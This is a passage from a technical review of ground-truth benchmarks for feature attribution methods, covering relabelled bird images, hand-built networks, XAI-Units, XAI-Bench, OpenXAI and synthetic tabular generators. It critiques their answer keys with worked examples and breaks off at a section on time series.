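Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that two earlier benchmarks don't ensure that the model relies on the marked feature. Adebayo and others had placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and claimed that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these images and found that it was accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.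 They also criticise Yang and Kim's BAM datasets in which a dog appears only in certain scene classes, because the scene still identifies the class and a network doesn't need the dog. Yang and Kim had found that accuracy fell when they removed the dog, but Zhou and colleagues reply that a network may fail on images without the dog simply because they are unfamiliar.

### Relabelled bird photographs

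To ensure that the model uses the marked feature, Zhou and colleagues make a photograph's original content a poor guide to its label. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs per species of easily confused birds and trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, to distinguish two species at a time. Before training, they kept each photograph's label with probability r and otherwise swapped it for the other label. They then altered the photograph according to the resulting label, for example by adding a watermark only if that label was positive.

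Suppose a network ignores the watermark and identifies the original species with accuracy q. Its prediction matches the new label if it is right and the label was kept, or if it is wrong and the label was swapped. The swaps are random, so its accuracy on the new labels is

q·r + (1 − q)·(1 − r).

With q = 0.9 and r = 0.8 this is 0.74. The expression is linear in q, so its maximum, at q = 1 or q = 0, is the larger of r and 1 − r. A network that doesn't use the watermark can beat this maximum only by luck on a finite test set. When r = 0.5, the accuracy is 0.5 for every q. A network guessing at random has less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right, so a network that accurate must use the watermark.

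The paper has five manipulations of this kind:

- blurring everything outside a circle
- darkening the centre of the photograph
- shifting the hue within a vertical stripe
- replacing some pixels in a vertical stripe with random colours
- printing "IMG" and four random digits somewhere inside a rectangle.

The ground truth is every pixel that any of the possible alterations could change, which for the watermark means the whole rectangle. Zhou and colleagues chose this definition because a network can also rely on the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can use only the top and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. For such a network, an attribution that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image is correct.

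In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and altered only the positive images. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, they expected nearly all of the attribution to fall in the marked region, whatever its size. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in a region covering 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. They show the shares for the other methods only in plots.

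The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can hide a watermark that is present but can hardly construct one that is missing. They also computed attributions at intermediate stages of training, as the network became more accurate and so relied more on the manipulation. Only SHAP, on watermarks, gave the manipulation clearly more attribution as this reliance grew. When they varied the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels, the share of SHAP's attribution that fell on the watermark grew with the size, so SHAP was weakest on the small watermarks that people are most likely to miss.

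However, the expectation of 100% is too strict for some of the manipulations. The accuracy bound applies to networks that use only pixels outside the marked region, not to networks that combine them with the pixels inside. The brightness of the surroundings helps to show whether the centre of a photograph has been darkened. With r = 0.5 the surroundings are independent of the new label, but they share the scene's lighting with the centre, which makes them a potential suppressor. An accurate heatmap for a network that compares the two would put some attribution outside the mask. The same could happen with the hue shift, but it is less likely with the watermark, because its black and white letters stand out by themselves.

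Zhou and colleagues state that features outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy, but they did not test for such comparisons, so part of the missing 31% may be correct. Their design also contains natural correlations between relevant and irrelevant pixels, which BAM's pasted objects lack, but the answer key does not account for them.

### When the bird predicts the label too

Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks with r ranging from 0.5 to 1, and all of them exceeded 95% accuracy. At r = 0.8, a network can predict 80% of the labels from the species and all of them from the manipulation. One network might use only the manipulation while another combines it with the species, and both might be perfectly accurate. Their correct attributions differ, but we can't tell from accuracy which network we have. Perfect accuracy proves only that the manipulation is responsible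 for the last 20 percentage points. At r = 1, a perfectly accurate network could ignore the manipulation entirely.

To narrow the range, they compute Shapley values with two players, the manipulated region M and the rest of the image O. The payoff a(S) is the network's expected accuracy when only S is known. Without any information it is 0.5. The manipulation determines the label, so a(M) equals the full accuracy p, while a(O) is at most r. Averaging over the two orders gives M the Shapley value

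v(M) = ½[(p − 0.5) + (p − a(O))].

The values of M and O add up to p − 0.5. M's share of this sum is (2p − 0.5 − a(O))/(2p − 1), which is at least 1.5 − r for a perfect network. So M should receive 100% of the attribution at r = 0.5, at least 70% at r = 0.8 and at least 50% at r = 1.

The 50% is odd because a manipulation that the network ignores should get zero attribution under a model-based definition. It arises because Zhou and colleagues compute a(M) by considering all images in the dataset with the same content in region M, as the observational Shapley value does. Those images all have the same label, so a(M) equals p even for a network that never uses M. Zhou and colleagues call this implication counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

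For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose. The gradient's share also stayed in the predicted range, but only for images with the watermark. The shares showed no such trend for the other manipulations, and it made no clear difference whether the two species looked alike. Zhou and colleagues find the disagreement with the Shapley range concerning, but it is weaker evidence against the methods than their failures at r = 0.5, because a method can describe a network faithfully and still fall outside the range.

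### A network that counts coloured pixels

Relabelling forces a network to use a feature but does not determine how the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues remove this uncertainty by setting every weight by hand instead of training the network. Their main network receives an image of four patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). It must identify the colour with the most pixels. The patches vary in shape, size and position, and about half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

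The building block is ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network works in five steps:

1. It tests whether a whole number x is greater than i by computing ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)). For x = 7 and i = 4 this is 3 − 2 = 1, and for x = 4 it is 0.
2. It tests whether x equals N by subtracting the result for "greater than N" from the result for "greater than N − 1". For N = 5, the difference is 1 only if x is 5.
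3. It recognises a colour such as orange, (255, 127, 0), by adding the three tests for red, green and blue and subtracting 2. After another ReLU, the result is 1 only if all three match.
4. Convolutional layers add up these ones over the image, which gives the number of pixels of each colour.
5. The last layers pass the counts on unchanged, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each count and dividing by the sum.

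An extra orange pixel makes the answer "orange" more probable, and an extra blue pixel makes it less probable. Therefore, if the answer is "orange", the answer key gives +1 to each orange pixel, −1 to each pixel of the other patch colours and 0 to the background.

To imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues also added channels that respond to any colour other than the four patch colours and the background. They connected these channels to the counting layers with random weights, so a single black pixel can change the counts unpredictably.

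They scored each method with an F1 score, which combines precision (here the same as relevance mass accuracy) with recall, and set 0.5 as the pass mark. A failure proves that a method is not reliable for every network of this type, but a pass does not prove that it is. The results were:

- **Integrated Gradients** and **occlusion**, which covers small squares of the image and records the change in output, failed with the usual black baseline and passed with the true background colour. Black looks almost the same as (20, 20, 20), but it triggers the erratic channels. Integrated Gradients then gave background pixels random positive and negative scores.
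- **DeepSHAP**, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, even for neighbouring pixels of the same colour. It passed when only the size of the scores counted and failed when the sign mattered.
- **LIME** treats each segment of the image as one feature, so its result depended on the segmentation. It failed with one older algorithm, passed narrowly with another and did best with the Segment Anything Model, a modern segmentation network.
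- **Grad-CAM** and two methods that search for an informative mask passed, but only for pixels with positive contributions and against a blurred answer key. The coarseness of Grad-CAM's heatmap lowered its precision.

A second hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. The usual black baseline matches this background, and Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepSHAP were almost perfect. Integrated Gradients had failed on the first network, and the method had not changed. As with the grey floor of CLEVR-XAI, its success depended on a baseline that matches the background.

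The answer key for the colour network is a reliable guide to which pixels matter, but less reliable on how much they matter. Suppose an image has 120 orange, 118 blue and 100 green pixels. Removing a blue pixel raises the probability of orange from 88% to 95%, while removing a green one raises it by only about a billionth, because softmax is exponential. Both pixels are marked −1 in the key, so a method that accurately reported this difference would lose recall.

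Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check deletion tests and the insertion test, which adds pixels to an empty image in order of importance. They ranked eight methods with each test and compared the rankings with the ground-truth ranking. The rank correlation was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion with the erratic channels, and 0.42 and 0.61 without them. This supports the worry that altered images make such tests unreliable, but part of the change may come from the ground truth, which counted only positive contributions with the erratic channels and all contributions without them.

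### Unit tests for single behaviours

Programmers write unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the idea to attribution, mostly on tables. Each of their table datasets comes with a hand-built network that computes one simple kind of function exactly. They also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, on the same data. The following errors are mean squared differences from the answer key, for the hand-built network and then the trained one:

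| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
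| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 |

DeepLIFT passes the difference between the actual output and a baseline output back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. All methods did well on the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues say LIME and KernelSHAP were weak elsewhere because they rely on linear approximations.

In the cancellation test, one feature can switch off the effect of another. The paper's example is a normal temperature reading, which would usually lower a patient's predicted risk but means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The hand-built network performs the cancellation with a ReLU that outputs zero. Its gradient is then zero, so the gradient-based methods assign both features zero attribution. These methods did better on the trained network, and Lee and colleagues suspect that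 training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. The trained network has a squared error of 0.160 on its own task, so it doesn't compute quite the same function as the hand-built one.

Even when the function is known, there is more than one way to divide credit between features that act together. Suppose a feature x has weight 1 when a switch c is off and weight 3 when it is on. With x = 2 and c on, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues set x to zero first, which removes the whole output, so their answer key gives x 6 and the switch 0. If the switch is turned off first, the output falls from 6 to 2, so the switch gets 4 and x gets 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving x 4 and the switch 2, so exact Shapley values count as wrong in this test.

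The cancellation test uses the opposite order and removes the switch first. If the cancelled contribution is 6, the key is +6 for the feature and −6 for the switch, while the Shapley values are +3 and −3. Removing the feature first would give zero to both, the answer that gradient-based methods are marked down for giving. Much of the ranking in these two columns therefore depends on the order of removal, which the networks don't determine.

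A similar problem affects another test, which covers features whose zero value is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. But their answer key is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, so the correct score for a feature that is already zero is zero.

Hand-built networks did help to find a software fault. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should receive no attribution. The DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built network. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applies to the probabilities instead of the class scores. When they corrected it, the error fell to zero. On trained networks the faulty version had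 an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark that used only trained networks would probably not have revealed the fault.

*XAI-Units* also covers images and text, but with trained models. The images show geometric shapes or dinosaurs on photographs of textures. When every shape appears equally often on every texture, three gradient-based methods put 94% to 96% of their attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, and 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer may draw more freely on distant parts of the image. If so, the lower share could be accurate, but because nobody set the transformer's weights, there is no known correct attribution to check it against. For text, they fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever the rare word "bumfuzzle" appears. In the version most strongly trained to do this, deleting words one at a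 time identified the trigger perfectly, while Integrated Gradients attributed very little to it.

### Measuring a trained model instead of building one

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that trains a model on data and then measures the model's behaviour. It extends the part-removal approach of FunnyBirds to images, time series and tables. The images are black-and-white silhouettes of the cartoon birds. Each time series records the distance from the centre to successive points on a silhouette's outline, so a wing becomes a stretch of the series. The tables have three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the features' sines exceeds 0.6.

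Their main score, similarity, treats the attribution and the ground truth as distributions and adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. A perfect match gives 1. For images they also report a variant of AUROC:

| Method | Images, similarity | Images, AUROC | Time series, similarity | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
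| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |

On images, LIME ranks last on one score and first on the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the segmentation step separates the bird from the background, so LIME assigns little or no importance to the background, but LIME still divides importance incorrectly among the bird's parts.

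The gradient's near-perfect result on tables follows almost directly from how the ground truth is computed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure a feature's importance by lowering the feature's value by 0.01 and recording the change in output. For a smooth model, this change is approximately 0.01 times the derivative, and the gradient method returns the derivative. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values instead measure the contribution of the feature's whole value. In the earlier credit example, the slopes were (3, 1, 0) and the contributions (3, 4, 0). Scaled to sum to 1, these have a similarity of only 0.68, although both are correct. The scores of 0.60 to 0.64 for the methods that measure contributions may therefore be poor evidence of their quality.

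For the time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a wing by deleting it from the silhouette and tracing the outline again, keeping the original centre so that the distances remain comparable. But removing the wing usually changes the length of the outline, so points after the wing move to other positions in the series. The measured change probably reflects both this shift and the loss of the wing. They attribute KernelSHAP's very low score to the method's assumption that time steps are independent, and add that the small reference dataset they gave it may have contributed.

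### Correlations that only training would exploit

A hand-built network has the same weights whatever data it receives. In the two-feature example, a trained linear classifier relies more on the suppressor as the noise correlation c rises, but with hand-set weights, raising c from 0 to 0.9 doesn't change the gradient. Testing a hand-built network on correlated data therefore doesn't show how the gradient method behaves on a network trained on such data. Training a network on the images in *AttributionLab* wouldn't help much either, because the background has the same colour everywhere and so contains no noise that the network could subtract from the patches.

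Researchers can build a suppressor into a network by hand. The weighted sum in *XAI-Units* becomes x1 − x2 if the weights are 1 and −1. Setting x2 to zero changes the output by the full value of x2, so the answer key credits x2, the suppressor. Input × Gradient would score perfectly, and the activation pattern, which gives x2 zero, would count as wrong. This tests whether a method reflects the model's arithmetic, but not whether a network trained on photographs would learn to use the suppressor or how heavily it would rely on it. Networks trained on the same correlated data may also differ from one another.

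Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real applications. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do train models on their tables, but the inputs form a full grid, where every value of one feature can occur with every value of the others, so the design doesn't build in any correlation for a model to exploit.

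Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before using it on a real model, by training other models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. If the developers insert this feature into their own data, the correlations among the original features remain, but the inserted feature has only the correlations they give it.

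## Tabular data with a chosen correlation: XAI-Bench and OpenXAI

Someone who generates a table from a formula can choose the correlation between its columns. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a software library built on this idea. In its main datasets, a single parameter, ρ, sets the correlation between every pair of columns. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) instead made the columns independent within each group of rows, so that the same ground truth would apply to any accurate model.

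### How XAI-Bench generates a table

In the five-column version, Liu and colleagues draw each row from a multivariate normal distribution. Every column has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of columns has correlation ρ. The label is a sum of one function per column, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with no added noise. In the linear dataset, the columns have weights from 0 to 4. In the nonlinear one, the raw label is sin(x1) + |x2| + x3² + exp(x4), and the fifth column contributes nothing. Liu and colleagues train a model on 1,000 rows and explain its predictions for 100 others.

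A known distribution makes Shapley values computable. The calculation needs the expected output of the model for every subset of known features, which is 32 subsets for five columns. In a real health table, the expected output for a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 130 and a waist of 94 cm would have to come from people with exactly those values, and there may be none. For a normal distribution there is a formula. If the known features have values x_K, the unknown ones (U) are again normally distributed, with

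mean μ_U + Σ_UK Σ_KK⁻¹ (x_K − μ_K) and covariance Σ_UU − Σ_UK Σ_KK⁻¹ Σ_KU,

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. (The paper prints a plus sign in the covariance, which must be a slip, since knowing one feature cannot make another less certain here.) With two columns, ρ = 0.8 and x2 = 1, the formula gives x1 a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. One can then run the model on values drawn from this distribution and average the outputs. Liu and colleagues give similar formulas for mixtures of normal distributions and for count data.

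### What it means to remove a feature

This formula supplies the expectations for the observational Shapley value, while the interventional version ignores the correlation. Take the model f = x1, which never uses x2, with ρ = 0.8 and a row where both features are 1. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | Breaking the correlation | Conditioning on the data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
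| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If x1 comes first, it gets 1 and x2 gets 0 in both columns. If x2 comes first, it gets 0 when we break the correlation, leaving 1 for x1, but 0.8 when we condition on the data, leaving 0.2 for x1. Averaging the two orders gives x1 and x2 Shapley values of 1 and 0 in the interventional version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the observational one. For any row, the observational values are x1 − ρx2/2 and ρx2/2. If x2 were −1, they would be 1.4 and −0.4, so x2 would appear to lower the prediction even though the model ignores it.

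Chen and colleagues report the main argument on each side. Janzing and others objected to the 0.4, as did Sundararajan and Najmi, who proposed an axiom called Dummy that requires a value of zero for any feature that can never change the output. If the score is f = x1, an applicant who raised x2 to improve it would be wasting effort.

Frye and others objected to breaking the correlation because the model then has to process impossible data points. In the example, a row with x1 = 1 should have x2 near 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of −2 is more than four standard deviations away, but when x2 is drawn independently, about 2% of draws are that low or lower. Such rows do no harm when f is exactly x1, but a trained network was not trained on them and may return anything, and these outputs are included in the average.

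Chen and colleagues identify a use for the credit that the Dummy axiom forbids. A lender may leave a sensitive attribute out of a model that still relies on it through correlated features. Observational values can reveal this, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can too. They also found that interventional values can spread credit among correlated features if the model does. In the gene experiment, the observational ranking had recovered more of the true genes from a sparse model than the interventional ranking had. When they trained an elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated genes, the interventional values spread the credit as well.

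*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy" and lists Aas and Frye as supporters of the interventional version, while Chen and colleagues list them as supporters of the observational one. Such confusion is easy with SHAP because, according to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined it with observational expectations but approximated these with interventional ones in practice.

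*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the attributions depend on where the correlation comes from. Instead of conditioning on a feature's value, it intervenes to set that value, and any features it causes change in response. If a hidden confounder drives both features, setting x2 doesn't affect x1, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected x1 to 0.8, so x1 gets 0.6 and x2 gets 0.4. The correlation matrix is the same in both cases, so we cannot determine from XAI-Bench's ρ which one applies.

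### Scores at a moderate correlation

Two of XAI-Bench's five scores show the effect of this dispute most clearly. To compute *faithfulness*, XAI-Bench averages the model's output over plausible values of each feature in turn, given all the others, and records how much the output changes. The score is the correlation between these changes and the attributions. *GT-Shapley* is the correlation between the attributions and the true Shapley values. Both scores are observational by default, but the library also offers interventional versions.

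The table gives results for a neural network on the nonlinear dataset with ρ = 0.5, and for decision trees on imitations of two real datasets:

| Method | Faithfulness, ρ = 0.5 | GT-Shapley, ρ = 0.5 | Faithfulness, wine | GT-Shapley, wine | GT-Shapley, forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.528 | 0.945 | – |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.810 | 0.534 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.368 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
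| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.530 | 0.034 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | −0.127 | −0.042 | −0.064 | 0.105 |
| L2X | 0.000 | −0.014 | −0.030 | −0.108 | 0.031 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.004 | −0.007 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features. MAPLE fits a local model after selecting both neighbouring rows and features, and breakDown adds features greedily, starting with those that affect the output most. L2X learns which features share the most information with the output. Liu and colleagues attribute its failure to their using only 1,000 training samples, compared with the million its original developers used.

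SHAPR scores better than SHAP on GT-Shapley partly because the metric uses observational Shapley values as the ground truth, while SHAP assumes independent features and so estimates interventional values. In the example above, a method that correctly computed the interventional values of 1 and 0 would still differ from the ground truth of 0.6 and 0.4.

The other scores agree only loosely with these two. On *infidelity*, which compares the attributions with the effect of adding noise to the features, MAPLE is best and L2X second. On *monotonicity*, which checks whether the features' effects increase in the expected order as they are added, random attributions get 0.525 and the best method only 0.562. On *ROAR*, which retrains the model after removing the top features, SHAPR is best at ρ = 0.5, but on the wine data it gets 0.549, below the 0.698 of random attributions.

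### What happens as the correlation rises

Liu and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 0.99 and found that faithfulness generally fell. On the linear dataset, most methods scored above 0.9 at ρ = 0, while LIME lost as much as 90% of its score at ρ = 0.99. MAPLE was fairly stable on the nonlinear and piecewise constant data. The results also depended on the type of model. With linear regression on the piecewise constant data, most methods did well up to ρ = 0.75. MAPLE did much worse on decision trees than on the other models.

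A score can fall without the attribution getting worse, because the output changes it is compared against also depend on ρ. Consider the model 2·x1 + x2 with a third column that it ignores, and the row (1, 0, 1.25). The interventional Shapley values are (2, 0, 0) at any correlation. At ρ = 0, averaging over one feature at a time changes the output by (2, 0, 0), so these values have a faithfulness of 1. At ρ = 0.8, the other two columns predict 0.56 for x1 and 1 for x2. The changes are now 2 × 0.44 = 0.89 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for the third column, and the faithfulness of the same attribution drops to 0.41.

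Part of the decline that Liu and colleagues measured must therefore come from scoring interventional methods against observational removal. The size of that part is hard to estimate without running the interventional scores at each ρ. LIME has the additional problem that it ignores the correlations when it samples around the row, so it evaluates the model on unlikely rows. MAPLE relies on neighbouring training rows, which may explain its stability.

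Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) presented a comparison of five methods on XAI-Bench at the WorldS4 conference in July 2026. According to their abstract, correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, and MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. They also report that quality fell as the number of columns grew, especially for LIME, and that exact methods became infeasible beyond ten columns. These findings point in the same direction as those of Liu and colleagues, but the abstract gives no numerical results and doesn't name the scores used, so it is weak support for a ranking of methods. If the scores were the default ones, the changing standard of comparison could account for some of the effect of correlation here too.

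### Imitating a real table

XAI-Bench can also copy the correlations of a real dataset. For a collection of 4,898 wines with 11 measured properties and a quality rating, Liu and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They rescaled each property to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the covariance matrix of the real wines.
2. They drew artificial wines from a normal distribution with that matrix.
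3. They labelled each artificial wine using the ratings of the most similar real ones.

They did the same with 12 features of forest fires. They compared each real column with its artificial counterpart using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The average was 0.20 for wine and 0.17 for fires, which they consider a good fit. This check does not test relationships between columns. The covariance matrix preserves linear correlations between pairs of features, but a normal distribution cannot reproduce curved relationships or correlations that exist only in certain kinds of wine.

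Their second check is less convincing. They trained one set of models on the real wines and another on the artificial wines, then compared the explanations of both on real test wines. The mean squared difference was at most 0.052 for every method, against 1.988 for random attributions. But the random attributions came from a standard normal distribution, and the mean squared difference between two independent sets of such numbers is about 2, whatever the data. L2X had the smallest difference, about 0.001, although its scores were no better than chance. Its weights add up to 1 over 11 features, so the weights are small and differ little between models.

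### OpenXAI: independence as a condition for the answer key

Agarwal and colleagues raise a different concern about correlated columns. If a label depends only on A and B, but a model predicts it from their correlates C and D, a correct attribution is scored as wrong against a key that lists A and B. They criticize XAI-Bench, among others, for this. The criticism applies to a key derived from how the labels were made, but the XAI-Bench scores above come from the trained model's outputs, so the key for a model that relied on C and D would reflect that.

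Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make a related criticism that many tabular benchmarks define feature importance once for the whole table, so the ground truth is the same for every row and every trained model.

OpenXAI's generator, SynthGauss, lets importance vary between groups of rows. It creates rows with 20 columns and groups them into ten clusters. For each cluster, it marks each column as relevant with probability 0.25, which gives five relevant columns on average. It also draws weights between −1 and 1 for each cluster. The label depends on the weighted sum of that cluster's relevant columns. Within a cluster, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the columns are independent.

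Across the whole table, the first ten columns are slightly correlated with each other. The first cluster is centred at 6 on the first column and at 0 on all the others, the second is centred at 6 on the second column and at 0 on all the others, and so on. If the clusters are equal in size, each of the first ten columns has a variance of 4.24 and each pair of them has a covariance of −0.36, so the correlation is −0.08. The last ten columns are independent of everything else.

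The correlation is slight, but the clusters create a stronger dependence that affects the answer key. A model must identify a row's cluster to predict its label, and the clearest sign of the third cluster is a value near 6 in the third column. Yet the key marks that column as irrelevant in that cluster with probability 0.75. A gradient may match the key, since a small change from 6 to 6.1 doesn't alter the cluster. A method that compares 6 with the average value would rightly credit the column.

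Agarwal and colleagues give a theorem that the most accurate model will follow the ground truth if the columns are independent and the clusters are well separated. In the main text they extend this to "any accurate model", which the proof doesn't cover. Independence does help in practice, because a model that substitutes one column for another loses accuracy. If the label equals A, a linear model that uses C instead explains 90% of the variance when A and C have a correlation of 0.95, 25% at 0.5 and none at 0. Users can enter other covariance matrices, but then they lose this protection.

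For the published scores, Agarwal and colleagues used the coefficients of logistic regression models as ground truth, not the cluster masks. The gradient of such a model is always proportional to its coefficients, so the gradient method, SmoothGrad and a version of Integrated Gradients that skips the multiplication by the input got perfect or nearly perfect scores. On a table of 9,871 home-loan applications, LIME scored 0.91 for agreement with the most important features, while SHAP scored 0.20 and Gradient × Input 0.21, close to the 0.15 of random attributions. SHAP and Gradient × Input measure contributions, while the coefficients are slopes, as in the credit example, so these low scores are weak evidence about the quality of the two methods.

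### Redundant columns and noise columns

*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier generator with two kinds of unimportant column. It draws the informative columns with a copula, which lets the user choose each column's distribution separately from the dependence between columns. It then adds redundant columns, which are random mixtures of the informative ones, and nuisance columns of unrelated noise.

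In one experiment, raising the correlation between two informative columns from 0 to 0.5 shrank the SHAP values. When SHAP was given the uncorrelated data as its reference set, the values for the same network returned nearly to their original level. The change had come from the average against which SHAP measures each prediction, not from anything the network had learned. In another experiment, adding two redundant and two nuisance columns changed the SHAP values considerably, and adding up the parts did not recover the original values. Some of the change in credit may be correct, since a redundant column contains signal from the informative columns and a network can use it in their place.

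The newest of these benchmarks, from May 2026, again uses plain noise columns. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) generates three tables, each with 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. Five columns are informative in the linear and the sparse nonlinear table, and six in the table with interactions, where one class score is x0·x1 + x2. The ground truth comes from the function that generated the labels. For the linear table, it is each weight times the feature's distance from its mean. The paper describes the other 14 or 15 columns as noise, and its description of the datasets mentions no correlation between columns.

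Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, computes the gradient for every training row and finds the directions in which these gradients are consistently large. It filters the gradient of a new row through these directions and multiplies the result by the input. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the ground truth, then the false-positive attribution:

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
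|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |

Spreading attribution evenly across the columns would put 0.75 of it on noise columns in the first two tables and 0.70 in the third. All methods therefore beat chance, though LIME barely does so on the third table. Katakam scores only rows that the network classified correctly, because the ground truth may not describe how the network reached a wrong answer.

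That precaution may not be enough. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training rows of the two nonlinear tables and about 85% on test rows, although the labels contain random noise. To fit noisy labels perfectly, a network has to tell individual rows apart, and the noise columns are well suited for this. Some of the attribution to those columns therefore probably describes the network correctly. If so, a filter that removes it makes the attribution reflect the data better but the model less accurately. Katakam also removed top-ranked features from two real tables and retrained the network. AGOP-IxG came last on one table and third of five on the other, but the differences between methods were tiny.

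The filter would not help against a suppressor. For the model x1 − x2, every gradient is (1, −1), so the filter keeps only that direction and does not reduce the weight of the suppressor x2.

### One correlation for every pair

Giving all pairs the same positive correlation treats each column as a mixture of one common factor and its own noise. With five columns, the shared correlation can't go below −0.25, because five quantities can't all move strongly against one another. Correlations in real tables vary more. In a health survey, body mass index and waist circumference are closely related, while other pairs may be unrelated or move in opposite directions. The wine imitation needs 55 separate correlations for its 11 columns. Varying a single ρ can show whether a method is sensitive to correlation at all, but a result at ρ = 0.5 doesn't show how the method would perform on a real table whose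 correlations average 0.5.

XAI-Bench has columns that look irrelevant but are correlated with relevant ones. In the linear dataset at ρ = 0.5, the column with weight 0 has a correlation of 0.62 with the label, almost as high as the 0.68 for the column with weight 1. This is the reverse of a suppressor, because the column is associated with the target but the best model doesn't need it. The other columns determine the label completely, so there is no noise to subtract. In OpenXAI's clusters, no column shares noise with any other, and neither do the nuisance columns of Barr and colleagues. The wine imitation has realistic correlations, but its labels come from similarity across all 11 properties, so nobody knows which, if any, are irrelevant.

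A small change to XAI-Bench's weights, which are all zero or positive in the linear dataset, could produce a suppressor. If the label is 2·x1 − x2 and ρ = 0.5, the covariance between x2 and the label is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. For normally distributed features, this makes x2 independent of the label, but a model still needs x2 to predict the label without error. At ρ = 0.4 or 0.6, the covariance is −0.2 or 0.2, so x2 is informative on its own.

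## Time series with a signal at a known place

A multivariate time series is a grid with one row per channel, such as a sensor, and one column per time step. Most ground-truth benchmarks for time series fill this grid with background noise and add a signal to a known set of cells, which then serve as the ground truth. (The September 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which turns the outlines of birds into series, is an exception.)

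### Correlation over time and between channels

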